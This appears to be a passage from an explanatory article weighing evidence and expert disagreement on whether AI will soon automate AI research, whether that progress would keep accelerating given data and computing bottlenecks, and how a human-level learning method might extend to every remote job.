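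Google's executives have since sounded more excited. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Sundar Pichai told investors in late October that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. These remarks are weaker evidence than the October report, which at least included measurements.

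METR and Google DeepMind could both be right, because they studied different companies with different indices. Anthropic may have benefited more from its models, or benefited sooner. But neither result is directly about learning on the job. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Naam argues that progress on real work is slower. Inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

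Anthropic's staff also said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, that gain only doubled the pace of progress. They were probably exaggerating, and they did not have the model for the whole period. But the gap between the two figures also fits Erdil's view that AI research depends on much more than researchers' labour.

#### Whether faster research would keep getting faster

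If AI doubled the pace of research but sped it up no further, every forecast date would move closer, but superintelligence wouldn't arrive within a few years. That would require each generation of AI to build the next one faster than it was itself built. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether it would keep accelerating. Erdil puts the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

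A made-up example illustrates the disagreement. If one generation takes 12 months to build, the next 6, the next 3 and so on, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 24 months. Forethought argues that shortages of data would lengthen every step by a similar proportion. If each step took 50% longer, they would take 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on. Progress would still accelerate, but the whole series would take 36 months.

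Forethought gives two main reasons to expect such delays. First, models learned today's techniques from millions of articles and programs written by people, but people won't have written anything about techniques that AI has just invented. A model that learns inefficiently can't master a new technique from one paper, so AI would have to write a large body of practice material for each technique. Second, developers have improved their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate good work, but experts can't demonstrate work that is better than any person has done. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the process take more than twice as long.

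A shortage of computing could be worse, because it could stop the steps from getting shorter. A thousand AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Erdil also argued that many important discoveries work only in very large training runs, so researchers can't find them with small experiments. Forethought agrees that this could very plausibly stop progress from accelerating. But it classes this as a problem of computing rather than data, so its optimistic title doesn't answer Erdil's main argument.

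Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each improvement cost more than the last. This suggests that good ideas are getting harder to find. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

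#### Whether the discoveries would include better learning

Faster research would not necessarily produce a human-level learner. Forethought points out that people prove that such efficient learning is possible, and lists several ways AI might achieve it. Researchers could find a better way to train models from scratch, improve in-context learning, have models generate their own practice from a little real experience, or replace the current approach entirely.

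In-context learning seems the most promising of these because it has improved a great deal in the past year, as the game results show. There is less reason to expect a breakthrough in training from scratch. Forethought says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient such training has become, so we can't assume that doubling the pace of AI research would double the pace at which its sample efficiency improves.

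In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three researchers outside the largest companies discussed what could go wrong. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at anything people turn into a test but never learns to generalise, and continual learning remains unsolved. He thought this unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people, then seems dumb after about a month of use. He thought this cycle might continue for longer than people expect, because the weakest part of a model's judgement limits what it can do.

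### From a better learning method to every remote job

To automate every remote job, a learning method that AI develops on programming and mathematics would also have to work in fields such as claims handling. Forethought argues that it probably would, because learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained models do. For example, the AlphaZero method can learn both chess and Go, although a network it has trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, people can learn string theory with a learning ability that evolved among hunter-gatherers.

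The transformer, which Forethought also mentions, was built for text and later worked for images, but it needed huge numbers of images to learn from. The human example is better, since people do learn new subjects from little experience. However, developers would choose a method by its results on tasks they can check quickly, and it might be much less efficient where feedback is slow and vague, as in management consulting. To address this, Forethought proposes testing each method on tasks very unlike those used to develop it, such as using accounting software and badly designed government computer systems.

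The system would then need experience of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Local knowledge would take longer to collect, because the system would have to follow the one person who has it. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought expects many to share it if the developer promises to use each company's data only in that company's copy of the model. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the rapid progress in AI research.

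If so, a machine able to do most remote jobs would follow soon after a human-level learner. Covering *every* remote job might take longer, since some employers face little competition and in some jobs it takes years to find out whether a decision was right. Actual automation could take longer still. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but still doesn't expect everyone to lose their work suddenly. That is compatible with Patel's date for superintelligence, because Narayanan was talking about employment and Patel about what AI will be able to do.

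Some of these forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Many of those games take a person dozens of hours, so beating them with no more practice than a person needs would be better evidence of human-level learning than solving ARC Prize's eight-minute puzzles. But Erdil's prediction doesn't limit how much the AI can practice.
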